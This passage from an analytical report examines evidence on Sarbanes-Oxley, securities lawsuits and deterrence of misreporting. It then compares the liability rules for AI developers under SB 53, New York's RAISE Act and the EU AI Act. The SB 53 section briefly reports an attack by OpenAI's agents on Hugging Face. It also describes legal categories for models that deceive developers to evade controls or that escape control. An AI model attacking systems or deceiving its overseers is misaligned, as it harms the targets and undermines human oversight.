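Two other studies found that share prices rose. *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) reports average gains for companies whose executives certified. Hirtle (2005), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, estimated that 40 banking groups gained between 0.85% and 1%, or $85 million to $100 million for a group worth $10 billion. Outsiders find it hard to value a bank's loans, so they may learn more from an oath by a bank's chief executive than from one by a retailer's. However, the gain on the day of certification was statistically significant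 only for banks that signed at least five days early. Hirtle suggests that the first few signatures settled most of investors' doubts about the other banks. The banks that signed early may also have had the least to hide.

None of these studies shows whether executives became more honest. A rise in a company's share price after it signs the certification shows only what investors believed. If investors already expected it to sign, the price won't move, but the fear of prison may still make the chief executive check next quarter's figures more carefully. The separate effects of the criminal penalties and the repayment of bonuses are even harder to measure, because both applied to almost every public company from the start, so there is no similar group to compare them with.

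### Fewer accounting tricks, at least at first

*Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2007) studied the accounts of 8,157 companies from 1987 to 2005. The researchers predicted each company's accruals from its change in sales and its stock of buildings and equipment, and treated any unexplained remainder as a sign of earnings management. These unexplained accruals rose to a peak during the scandals of 2000 and 2001, then fell significantly. The fall was about three times as large for accruals that raised profit as for those that lowered it, as we would expect if companies had become less willing to inflate their results.

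Some companies may have switched to changing their operations to reach profit targets, which researchers call real earnings management. Suppose a factory has fixed costs of $10 million and makes and sells 1 million units, so each unit carries $10 of those costs. If it makes 2 million units but still sells only 1 million, each unit carries $5, and half of the fixed costs are counted as part of the value of unsold stock instead of as an expense. Reported profit rises by $5 million, even though the company has sold no more than before.

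Cohen and colleagues found that such practices became less common before the Act and more common after it. Auditors find them harder to object to, since the company really did make the goods. They also aren't always misreporting, because a company that cuts its research budget to meet a target, and reports the cut accurately, may damage its future without misleading anyone. If executives did switch from false figures to wasteful decisions, the rules made accounts more truthful but did some harm to the businesses.

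Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the Act or bad publicity and prosecutions caused the fall in accruals. Accruals might have fallen anyway, because the scandal years were a peak.

Later work casts more doubt on the switch than on the initial fall. Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020), in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?*, replicated the original study "with mixed success". They supported many of its conclusions but found that both trends depended on some choices of method. *Earnings management in the short and long term post regulation periods* reports that both kinds of earnings management fell in the short term, with no switch from one to the other, but that accrual manipulation returned to its earlier level in the long run.

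### What companies got for the cost of section 404

Section 404 is easier to study because the SEC let companies delay compliance if their outside investors held shares worth less than $75 million. Iliev (2010), in *The effect of SOX section 404*, compared companies just above and just below that threshold, reasoning that they should otherwise be similar.

Companies that had to comply in 2004 reported lower accruals, including unexplained accruals, than those that could wait. This is some of the best evidence that any part of the Act changed what companies reported. But compliance raised audit fees by 86%, or about $528,000 for the average company in the comparison, worth about $135 million. Iliev concluded that, on balance, the Act reduced the market value of small companies.

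The comparison is imperfect because some companies took steps to stay under the line, according to a study that Coates and Srinivasan cite. It also can't show how section 404 affected large companies, since all of them had to comply. Large companies can afford compliance more easily, though. In 2004, companies worth more than $1 billion that filed a control report typically paid 0.13% of their revenue in audit fees, compared with 1.14% for companies worth up to $75 million, according to figures reproduced in RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?*

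Costs also fell after the first year, and in 2007 the regulators let auditors focus on the most important risks. By 2012, companies worth less than $10 billion were paying an average of about $350,000 for the auditor's work on controls.

McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues studied whether that work was worth its cost. From 2007, companies below the $75 million line also had to publish management's assessment of their controls, so the main remaining difference between them and larger companies was the auditor's opinion. In their summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they estimate that between 2004 and 2015, companies that needed this opinion had 25% higher overheads and 50% higher audit fees than exempt companies of similar size. They found no evidence that the companies that needed the opinion had more reliable accounts.

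By contrast, *Was Dodd-Frank Justified in Exempting Small Firms from Section 404b Compliance?* found that reporting quality got worse at exempt companies but not at others. It compares how the two groups changed over time, so anything else that hurt the smallest companies could produce the same result. This is less of a problem for McCallen and colleagues' comparison of companies close to the exemption cutoff.

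The share of companies that received an adverse auditor's opinion on their controls fell from 16.9% in 2005 to 2.4% in 2010. Controls may have improved, but auditors may also have become less demanding. McCallen and colleagues mention regulators' concern that companies paid less attention to controls between 2005 and 2009. Companies required to have the auditor's review spent more on controls again once regulators began pressing auditors harder in 2010.

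### Inspecting the auditors

Auditors largely policed themselves until 2002, when the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit supervised by the SEC. The board sets standards for auditors of public companies, inspects their work and disciplines them. It inspects the largest audit firms every year and publishes reports on them.

Inspections began at different times for different auditors, which gave researchers another comparison. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett's *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* found that investors reacted more strongly to a company's earnings news once its auditor had come under public oversight. For example, the same unexpectedly good profit might have raised the share price by 2% before oversight and 2.5% after (these numbers are invented). This suggests that investors found the figures more believable,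 but it doesn't directly show that the figures had become more accurate.

The inspections may also have driven out weak auditors. In a study described by Coates and Srinivasan, DeFond and Lennox found that 607 of 1,233 small audit firms stopped auditing public companies after the Act. The firms that left had done poorer work than those that stayed, and their clients got better audits from their new auditors. In another study Coates and Srinivasan cite, auditors uncovered 24% of the corporate frauds that came to light after the Act, up from 6% before it.

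Auditors still missed a great deal. Deloitte gave the investment bank Bear Stearns a clean report on January 28, 2008, less than seven weeks before it collapsed. A bank can fail without having misreported anything, but another study found that auditors as a group showed no ability to predict which banks were weak, while investors betting against the banks did.

Oversight also depends on who runs it. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, September 2026) raises the question of whether the SEC or a new board was softening inspection findings about the largest and most politically influential firms. It warns that weaker inspections could undo decades of improvement in audits.

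### Did the rules stop misreporting from spreading?

A rule can reduce misreporting without affecting its spread. Suppose 30 of 1,000 firms would misreport for their own reasons, and another 4 because a peer did. If a rule stops half of the first group and none of the second, the number of firms misreporting falls from 34 to 19, but 4 firms still misreport because a peer did.

The only direct evidence is the apparent pause in contagion from 2003 to 2005, which may just reflect imprecise estimates. Coates and Srinivasan also say that firms stopped copying their peers after 2002, but they cite an early version of the same restatement study, so their claim isn't independent support.

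A 2013 GAO survey of companies gives a little support to Gao and Zhang's theory that one company's controls also protect its peers. Of the companies that replied, 52% said the auditor's review of controls gave them more confidence in other companies' reports, but only 30% said it raised investors' confidence in their own. Companies therefore seem to have noticed a benefit from one another's compliance, though the two questions weren't quite the same and only a quarter of the companies surveyed replied.

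If controls do protect peers, comparing companies just above and below the $75 million line understates what controls achieve. Suppose that 10 in 100 companies would misreport without any controls, and that controls cut this to 6 in 100 at companies that must have them and 8 in 100 at exempt companies, because they are now under less pressure. A researcher comparing the two groups would find a difference of 2 in 100, even though controls cut misreporting by 4 in 100 at the companies that must have them.

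Researchers could also use the same line to help test whether misreporting spreads, by comparing companies whose closest competitors were just above it with companies whose closest competitors were just below it. If controls at one company also reduce misreporting by its competitors, the first group should misreport less. The test might find no difference even if controls do have this effect, because companies near the line are small, and in the restatement data firms seemed to imitate only larger ones.

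### Romano's case for making the rules optional

In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2004), the legal scholar Roberta Romano argued that the Act's corporate governance rules should be made optional for companies. She blamed election-year politics for the rules. Congress ignored the research, and the business groups and accountants whose position was closer to it had lost their credibility in the scandals.

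One of these rules requires every member of the audit committee to be independent of management. In a shorter version, *Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), Romano reports that none of the studies of company performance had found any benefit from independent audit committees. Later research supports part of Romano's wider argument. The Act bans auditors from selling many consulting services to the companies they audit, but studies have found little sign that such services made accounts worse. The later evidence on audit committees is less favorable to Romano. Coates and Srinivasan say that most studies associate independent committees with better financial reporting, though these studies mainly show correlation.

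A signature could also be more informative under an optional system, because investors can learn something from which companies choose to sign. They lose that information when the law requires every company to sign. *Do Ceo/Cfo Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) found that companies whose executives voluntarily certified their accounts were less likely to inflate their earnings.

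Robert Prentice and David Spence rejected Romano's account in a reply cited in *Quack Corporate Governance Round II* (2011). They disputed the claims that Congress had done harm by acting in haste and that research gave no support to the main governance rules.

Gao and Zhang instead object that a company choosing its own controls ignores how they benefit its competitors. Suppose controls would cost each of six similar companies $500,000 and save it $400,000, while also saving each of the other five $50,000. No company would buy them voluntarily, because it would lose $100,000. If the law makes all six buy them, each also saves $250,000 from its competitors' controls and ends up $150,000 better off.

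Iliev also found that small companies' share prices rose when the SEC extended their deadline for section 404. In the example, any company does best when it is exempt and its competitors comply, so investors would welcome an exemption even if the rule benefited companies as a whole. The rise in share prices therefore doesn't show that the controls weren't worth their cost.

Gao and Zhang's argument doesn't show that section 404 set the right minimum or that the smallest companies should have to meet it. It also doesn't answer Romano's objections to the rules on independent audit committees or consulting services, unless those rules also reduce manipulation.

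### The control system has the best support

Of the three main elements, the control system has the best evidence of making accounts more accurate. Iliev measured a change in the accounts themselves, and compared companies that differed mainly in whether the rule applied to them. Consistent with this, other research found that companies' earnings figures became more reliable after they fixed weak controls. When US banks had to start reporting on their controls in the early 1990s, the amounts they set aside for bad loans began to match their actual losses more closely.

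In Iliev's study, an outside auditor had to review the controls of the companies that complied, so some of the improvement may be due to the auditor. But later comparisons conflict on whether the auditor's review adds anything to management's own review, and the best evidence on inspections is about investors' trust.

The evidence is weakest for the signature, and its value depends on the controls. An executive can truthfully certify false accounts if nobody has told them about the problem. Good controls make that less likely, which is why section 302 requires executives to evaluate them. But the system can also reward executives for not finding out. Fewer than a third of companies that made a material restatement had previously reported a weakness in their controls, according to research that Coates and Srinivasan cite. After restating, the companies that had not reported a weakness were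 less likely to face lawsuits, SEC penalties or the departure of their managers than those that had, apparently because their executives could plausibly say they hadn't known.

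## Did enforcement and investor lawsuits deter peer firms?

Enforcement and investor lawsuits probably deterred peer firms to some extent. When American courts made it harder for shareholders to sue, companies in their jurisdictions seem to have misreported more. Several studies also found that firms reported more cautiously after a regulator or investors took action against a peer. It is less clear that punishing a firm stops its peers from copying it, because the punished cases tend to be the worst, which peers might not have copied anyway.

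### What an investor has to prove

American investors have two main ways to sue over a false statement. One is Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers the registration statement for a public share sale. Under the U.S. Code's *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*, a buyer can sue if, when it took effect, that document contained a material falsehood or misled readers by leaving out a material fact. The buyer doesn't have to prove that anyone lied or was careless. The company is strictly liable, so it can't defend itself by showing that it took care.

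Directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) can avoid liability by proving that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the document was true. The standard is the care a prudent person would take with their own property. They don't have to investigate passages that an expert, such as an auditor, has certified, but they must have had no reasonable ground to doubt them.

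Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general anti-fraud rule, covers much more, including press releases and calls with investors. But an investor who sues under it has to prove that the falsehood caused a loss and that the speaker acted with scienter, meaning they knew the statement was false or were reckless about it. Since the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, the complaint has to set out specific facts that strongly suggest scienter, and the investor can't demand the company's internal documents until a judge has let the case proceed.

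The 1995 act also shields many forecasts and plans from private lawsuits, though not from the SEC. According to the U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*, a listed company isn't liable for a forecast if either it labels the forecast as one and gives meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or the investor can't prove that an executive actually knew the forecast was false. On the statute's wording, good warnings can therefore protect even a forecast that its author didn't believe. The shield doesn't cover statements made in connection with an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first public share sale. The U.S. Code has a matching provision, with the same exclusion, for claims under Rule 10b-5.

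Finally, courts treat vague praise such as "world-class" as puffery rather than fact, reasoning that no sensible investor would rely on it. "Our safeguards are robust" may be puffery, but evidence can disprove "our safeguards blocked 98% of attacks". The law is therefore weakest against vague exaggeration, which is also the easiest kind for a rival to match.

### One false figure, two outcomes

Investors now sue over AI claims fairly often. Weiner (2026), in *Inflated AI claims are under fire—and the regulatory reckoning is coming*, counts 51 AI-related securities class actions in five years. In an invented example, a company sells its first shares at $40 each and claims in its registration statement that its AI agent resolves 80% of customers' requests without human help. The true figure is 55%. The executives believed the 80%, but an engineer had mistakenly included requests that the agent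 passed on to staff. When the company corrects the figure, its shares fall to $28, and $4 of that fall comes from a market-wide slump.

Under section 11, an investor who bought 1,000 shares in the offering has to prove only that the figure was false and material. If the investor lost $12 a share and the company proves that the market caused $4 of that, the company owes the investor $8,000. A director who asked to see the underlying data and had someone check it would probably owe nothing, but one who never asked might have to pay.

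Now suppose the company first publishes the figure in a press release a year later, and the investor buys 1,000 shares at $40 because of it. The mistake and the loss are the same, but nobody acted with scienter, so the investor recovers nothing. If the engineer had emailed the chief executive about the error before the release, the investor could win, but wouldn't have that email and couldn't demand it at the start of the case.

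| Statement | In the IPO registration statement (section 11) | In a press release a year later (Rule 10b-5) |
|---|---|---|
| "Our agent resolves 80% of requests", an honest error | Company liable | Not liable |
| The same, but executives know it is false | Company liable | Liable if the investor can show what they knew |
| "We expect it to resolve 95% next year" | No statutory shield, but the investor must still show that the forecast was misleading when made | Not liable if the warnings were adequate, or if the investor can't prove actual knowledge |
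| "Our agent is world-class" | Usually puffery | Usually puffery |

### Paying insiders to come forward

The engineer in the example could solve the investor's problem, but the law rewards people like that for informing the SEC rather than investors. Since 2010, the SEC has paid people whose original information leads to a successful case with penalties above $1 million. They receive 10% to 30% of the money collected, so a $20 million penalty would earn an informant $2 million to $6 million.

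Financial rewards seem to bring insiders forward. Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where an older law paid informants who reported fraud against the government, compared with 14% in other industries. Rewards could also make it riskier to copy a rival's misreporting, because an executive who wants to inflate a figure usually needs help, and each helper could report it.

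### How peers reacted to someone else's case

Jennings, Kedia and Rajgopal (2011), in *The Deterrence Effects of SEC Enforcement and Class Action Litigation*, found that firms cut their unexplained accruals after the SEC or investors took action against another firm in their industry. In data from 1976 to 2006, the cut equalled 14% to 22% of the peer firms' average return on assets. For a firm with $1 billion of assets and a typical profit of $50 million, that would mean $7 million to $11 million less profit from these accruals.

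Isolated actions had no effect on peers, and Jennings and colleagues conclude that deterrence probably takes sustained and repeated enforcement. That fits the theory that managers estimate the chance of punishment from the cases they see, since a single case might look like bad luck. But industries with repeated enforcement may be those where a boom has just ended, and accruals tend to fall after a boom anyway.

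The SEC doesn't always sustain its enforcement efforts. It brought accounting and auditing cases against 75 firms and individuals in fiscal 2024, down from 111 the year before, according to Cornerstone Research's *SEC Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Activity Plummeted in Final Year of Gensler*.

Investors seem to expect lawsuits to spread. *Spillover Effects in Securities Litigation* (Donelson, Flam and Yust, 2019) found that when shareholders sued one firm, shares in other firms in its industry fell by an average of 0.17%, or $17 million for a company worth $10 billion. Over 60 trading days, peers whose accounts looked more suspicious lost 2.7%, compared with 1.1% for the rest. Peers' financial reports improved in the following years.

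Those reports improved whether the suit later settled or was dismissed. Perhaps the filing alone is enough to worry managers. But investors could apparently tell early on which suits were stronger, because peers' shares fell by 0.25% around the filing of suits that later settled and by only 0.08% around those later dismissed. If managers could tell too, and fear of punishment was the cause, the stronger suits should have improved reporting more.

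A regulator may be able to improve peer firms' disclosures without punishing anyone. The SEC regularly reviews companies' filings and sends letters asking them to explain or improve their disclosures. Brown, Tian and Tucker (2018), in *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure*, compared the wording of companies' risk disclosures from year to year. Companies that had received no letter changed their wording more if the SEC had commented on the risk disclosures of the industry leader, a close rival or many peers. After a letter to the leader, they also wrote more about risks specific to themselves, which suggests they weren't just copying the leader's new text. They were later less likely to receive such a letter themselves. More specific wording isn't necessarily more truthful, but this is some of the clearest evidence that better disclosure can spread.

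### Punished cases are also the worst ones

Kedia and colleagues found no significant imitation after restatements that were punished, and they credited deterrence. But their estimates were imprecise, and the severity of the restatements could also explain the result, because they found no significant imitation after the most severe restatements either.

An example with invented numbers shows the problem. Suppose 100 restatements are severe and 100 are mild, and the authorities punish 80 of the severe ones and 10 of the mild ones. Peers copy a tenth of the mild cases and none of the severe ones, regardless of whether a case was punished.

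| | Severe | Mild | Copied | Share copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punished | 80 | 10 | 1 | 1% |
| Not punished | 20 | 90 | 9 | 8% |

Comparing punished cases with unpunished ones could make punishment appear to prevent most of the copying even if it had no effect. Publicity could bias the comparison in the other direction, because punished cases get more attention, and in the restatement data firms seemed more likely to copy cases they had probably heard about. If so, a lack of imitation would be stronger evidence of deterrence after a famous case than after an obscure one. Researchers can't assume that the two biases cancel out.

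*Punish One, Teach A Hundred* (D'Acunto, Weber and Xie, 2019) largely avoids this problem by comparing how different managers in China reacted to the same punishment. It covers listed companies that guaranteed the loans of private companies linked to their main owners. If the private company defaults, the listed company has to pay, and its small shareholders lose money. After regulators punished a company for abusing such guarantees, state-owned companies in the same area cut theirs by 2.4 percentage points of total assets, relative to local private-sector companies and to companies elsewhere.

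The reaction was stronger at state-owned companies with younger chief executives, who had more of their careers to lose. Fear of punishment can explain this difference better than the severity of the case, since older and younger executives in the same place saw the same case. The reaction was also about twice as large after punishments that attracted more attention.

However, these companies were reacting to a neighbor's punishment. When D'Acunto and colleagues defined peers by industry instead, they found no effect. All listed companies could read about every punishment on the regulator's website, so a published penalty may not deter much unless it feels close. The punished conduct also differed from publishing false figures, and private-sector companies barely reacted.

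American firms also seem to misreport less when the regulator is nearby. In *Do the SEC's Enforcement Preferences Affect Corporate Misconduct?*, Kedia and Rajgopal found that firms closer to the SEC, or in areas where it had been more active, were less likely to restate their accounts. The SEC was more likely to investigate nearby firms, which should have uncovered more misreporting there, so their lower restatement rate probably reflects better conduct.

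The SEC is more likely to investigate firms near its offices, for reasons that have little to do with how badly they misreported. Researchers could use this to separate the effect of punishment on peers from the effect of severity. Among restatements of similar size, they could compare how often peers copied the misreporting of firms near an SEC office and of firms far from one.

### What happened when courts made suing harder

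In July 1999, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, ruled in a case against the computer maker Silicon Graphics that investors needed facts strongly suggesting "deliberate recklessness". This was a stricter test than other courts used. The Ninth Circuit had been one of the easiest places to sue until then. After the ruling, the number of class actions fell 50% more there than elsewhere, according to the American Accounting Association's *Company lawsuit risk may be disagreeable to its execs but benefits investors* (2019).

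Hopkins (2012) notes in *Private Enforcement of Securities Laws and Financial Reporting Choices* that the court assigns judges to cases at random. The three judges split two to one, so a different draw might have produced the opposite ruling. Companies' behavior is therefore unlikely to have caused the change in the law. Severity isn't a problem either, because the ruling changed the risk for every company in the region.

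Hopkins compared likely lawsuit targets, mainly larger technology and retail companies, inside and outside the region. After the ruling, those inside reported an average of $13.5 million more revenue that their business didn't explain, or 3.7% of revenue for the quarter. Investors responded nearly 30% less strongly to surprisingly good revenue from these firms, which suggests that investors trusted it less. The firms also became nearly 3% more likely, relative to firms elsewhere, to face a restatement involving fraud, an SEC investigation or a lawsuit.

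Before the ruling, though, the western firms had reported unusually little of this unexplained revenue. Afterwards they reported about as much as firms elsewhere, so the ruling seems to have made unusually cautious firms about as cautious as the rest. In the published version, *Do Securities Class Actions Deter Misreporting?*, Hopkins (2018) found that restatements increased most at firms whose shares had done worst when the court announced its decision, so investors may have foreseen which firms' managers would take advantage of the ruling.

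The 1999 ruling came at the height of the internet boom, much of which was in California, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Franke, Huang and Li (2021), in *Securities Law Precedents, Litigation Risk, and Misreporting*, make this criticism of studies that rely on the one ruling, and add that courts in other regions were changing too. They instead collected 438 appeals-court rulings from across the country. They measured a court's leniency as the number of times it had upheld a dismissal minus the number of times it had reversed one.

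Three additional lenient rulings on accounting cases made a firm in the region about 23% more likely to misreport. On average, that would take the share of firms misreporting from 9.8% to roughly 12%. The effect appeared only where it was hard to tell whether managers had acted on purpose. Lenient courts made no difference to obvious fraud, probably because an investor can show scienter in such a case even before a strict judge.

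Franke and colleagues identify misreporting by later restatements, so their result could partly reflect companies being more willing to admit mistakes when they are less afraid of lawsuits. Investors also punished restatements less under lenient courts, which would make admitting a mistake less damaging. This can't explain Hopkins's revenue figures, which don't depend on companies admitting mistakes.

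None of these studies shows whether lawsuits stop misreporting from spreading, but their method could be used to test this. When a firm restates its financial statements, some of its peers will be headquartered under strict courts and others under lenient ones. All of them see the same case, with the same severity and publicity. If fear of lawsuits prevents imitation, the peers under lenient courts should copy the misreporting more.

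### Who pays for settlements

Critics doubt that class actions can deter executives, because the company and its insurer almost always fund the settlement (*SEC Investigations and Securities Class Actions*, 2012). Hopkins (2012) reports that directors and executives personally contribute about 0.4% on average. Gary Winnick, the founder of Global Crossing, paid $55 million, one of the largest sums ever for an individual, but had made more than $730 million by selling shares before the company collapsed.

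When a company pays to settle an investor lawsuit, its shareholders may end up compensating themselves. If a pension fund owns 2% of the company and has 2% of the claims against it, a $50 million settlement gives the fund $1 million and takes $1 million from the value of its shares. Lawyers' fees then leave the fund worse off. According to Hopkins, shareholders also recover only 2% to 3% of their losses. Compensation alone is therefore a poor justification for these suits.

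Deterrence is a better explanation, and executives can lose things other than money. *SEC Investigations and Securities Class Actions* found that top officers resigned more often after cases brought only by investors than after those brought only by the SEC. Donelson and colleagues cite evidence that insurers raise a firm's premiums and lenders raise its interest rates after investors sue. Managers' reporting also changed when the courts did, which would be hard to explain if managers had nothing to fear.

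Another complaint is that lawyers file many weak suits, which cost money to defend and weaken the threat to firms that did misreport. Critics usually point to how many suits courts dismiss. Donelson and colleagues reply that nearly all the costs, direct and indirect, fall on firms whose cases eventually settle. But a company may settle a weak case because fighting it would cost more, and a strict court may dismiss a good case because the proof was in documents the investors weren't allowed to see. *SEC Investigations and Securities Class Actions* concludes that class actions target violations at least as precisely as the SEC does.

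### Do firms say less when they fear lawsuits?

A company can avoid being sued over a forecast by not making one. In a letter to the SEC, the law professor Amanda Rose argued that excluding IPOs from the safe harbor for forward-looking statements stops management from making nearly any public projections at that stage, which hurts investors. The counterargument is that a company going public has no record of forecasts to judge it by and a strong reason to exaggerate. According to Corso (2026), in *SEC's Atkins Floats Litigation 'Safe Harbor' For Public Cos*, SEC chairman Paul Atkins suggested a different protection in February 2026, for listed companies that shareholders might sue for not reporting how highly publicized events had affected them.

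The evidence on how much companies disclose is mixed. In a study described by the American Accounting Association, Houston, Lin, Liu and Wei matched 467 companies in the Ninth Circuit with similar ones elsewhere. Before the 1999 ruling, both groups published about the same number of earnings forecasts. Three years after the ruling, the Ninth Circuit companies averaged 2.5 a year and the others 3.5. The pattern reversed after a 2007 Supreme Court decision made it easier to sue in the Ninth Circuit, so the internet boom can't easily explain the difference. In this study, the threat of lawsuits led companies to disclose more, perhaps because investors also sue over bad news that companies withhold.

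*Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure* (Bourveau, Lou and Wang, 2018) found the opposite for derivative lawsuits, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf, usually against its directors. As states made these suits harder to bring, companies published more forecasts and longer discussions of their results. *Shareholder Litigation Risk and Readability of Corporate Financial Disclosures* (Ganguly, Ganguly and colleagues, 2021) found that the risk of lawsuits also discourages readable disclosures. However, *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (2007) found that firms at greater risk wrote their warnings about forecasts in plainer language.

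Donelson and colleagues found a more troubling response among firms with weaker accounts. After a lawsuit against a peer, these firms became less forthcoming in their voluntary forecasts and relatively more optimistic, even as the required reports of peers in general improved. Some of them may have moved their exaggeration from audited accounts to forecasts, which have more legal protection.

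## Which certification and liability rules now bind AI developers?

California and the European Union can fine large AI developers for misleading statements about their models, and New York is due to gain the same power in January 2027. But none of these laws requires an executive to sign a safety report or an outsider to check it. A developer that sells shares to the American public has stricter duties, but they protect its investors rather than the people its models might harm.

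| Rule | Statements covered | Signature or outside check | Fault | Maximum penalty | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk, how the developer manages it and, for large developers, whether they follow their safety framework | None | No intent needed, but honest and reasonable statements are exempt | $1 million per violation | The state attorney general |
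| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Broadly as in California | None | Broadly as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | The state attorney general |
| EU AI Act | Information the European Commission requests from makers of general-purpose models | None | Intent or negligence | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission |
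| Federal Trade Commission Act | Claims likely to mislead reasonable customers on something that matters to them | None | None needed | Usually an order to stop, then over $50,000 for each breach of the order | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) |
| California's unfair competition law | Business practices and advertising likely to deceive the public | None | None needed | $2,500 per violation | Public prosecutors, and people who lost money |

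### What SB 53 bans

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, but most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), the full text of the law, bans two kinds of misleading statement. No covered developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it follows the safety framework that the law requires it to write, publish and obey. Both bans cover statements outside official reports, so a remark in an interview could break them.

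The attorney general doesn't have to prove that anyone lied, but a statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a developer announces that its new model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, citing an outside laboratory's test that found no danger, but the laboratory had tested an older model. If the developer had no way of knowing this, the statement is exempt. If the laboratory's report named the older model on its first page and nobody at the developer read it, the statement was honest but probably not reasonable. An honest but careless developer can therefore be liable, which it wouldn't be under Rule 10b-5. A careful developer is not liable, though it could be under Section 11, which imposes strict liability.

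The ban is narrow. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. It must also involve certain weapons, a model escaping control, or crimes or cyberattacks by a model acting without meaningful human oversight. A misleading benchmark chart or a false claim about how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice would normally fall outside the law.

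SB 53 prohibits smaller developers from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but its penalty clause mentions only large developers. Their penalties are capped at $1 million per violation, which is very little for companies of their size. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. That is more than $1 million every eight minutes. The law also doesn't specify whether a false sentence repeated in ten documents counts as one violation or ten.

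### What California's officials and the public get to see

Large developers must publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, which can be none. Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. An investigator could then compare what the developer knew with what it published, which is hard to do with an old benchmark table.

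Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Most kinds of incident count only if somebody died or was hurt, or if a catastrophic risk came about. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 isn't known to have injured anyone. It might still qualify under the remaining category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. But the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. So a developer could have no clear duty to report a serious break-in.

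Even reported incidents may stay out of public view. The reports are exempt from California's public-records law, and from 2027 the state will publish only anonymized totals. This makes sense for security, but rivals and researchers won't learn from those totals which developer had which incident. A researcher studying whether misreporting spreads would need that information, with dates.

SB 53 also protects employees who report a danger or a violation to the authorities, if their job involves managing these risks. Unlike the SEC's program, it doesn't pay them. Someone who plans to stay in the industry may value the protection more than money, but an informant who expects to be unemployable afterward gets more from the SEC's program.

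The law may lead developers to avoid misleading statements by saying less. A safety researcher who might speak frankly in an interview may now have to ask a lawyer first. The compulsory reports limit this somewhat, since a large developer can't stay silent, though it can write in vague terms. Evidence from finance is mixed on whether legal risk makes firms less open.

A California State Assembly committee analysis from shortly before the final vote listed TechNet, a technology lobby group, among those opposing the bill unless it was amended. The committee noted that some groups might not have had time to respond to recent amendments. The law does not apply where federal law overrides it. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Such an order can't cancel a state law by itself, because only Congress or a court can do that.

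### New York and the European Union

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The attorney general will be able to sue large developers that make false statements or fail to file required reports. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, which is less time than California allows. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted this difference when both laws were still bills.

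New York is also setting up an AI office inside its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The office could matter more than the size of the fines, because it can review each report as it arrives and ask questions, whereas an attorney general usually acts after something has gone wrong. The SEC's routine letters about companies' risk disclosures changed what other firms in the same industry wrote, even though the letters imposed no penalties.

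The EU's fines are much larger. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine the maker of a general-purpose model for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, intentionally or through negligence. The fine can be up to 3% of the company's worldwide revenue for the previous year. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 alone was about $33 billion, so a fine in 2027 could reach $1 billion.

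But this penalty covers what a developer tells the Commission when asked. A developer that gives the Commission accurate test results and publishes only a flattering selection of them hasn't broken that rule, though it may have broken another. The public then depends on the Commission to notice the difference and act on it.

### Consumer protection covers more kinds of claims

The two consumer-protection laws in the table are older and broader than SB 53. They don't mention AI, but they cover the benchmark scores that SB 53 leaves out.

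In 2025, the FTC acted against Workado for advertising its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said that independent testing had found the tool only 53% accurate on general text. It ordered Workado not to make such claims without evidence, but did not fine it. First cases typically end without a fine, so the main threat to a developer is the penalty for misleading customers again.

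Similar state laws can impose much larger penalties. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, based on about 240,000 violations at $1,250 each. An AI developer with millions of customers could also face a very large penalty if a court counted each customer who saw a false claim as a separate violation, although judges have a lot of discretion over both the count and the amount.

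These laws can also let prosecutors enforce voluntary promises. If a developer tells customers that it monitors its agents around the clock but doesn't, the statement can be deceptive even if no law requires the monitoring. California is now making this kind of argument against OpenAI.

### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026), published the same day. No court has ruled on the allegations.

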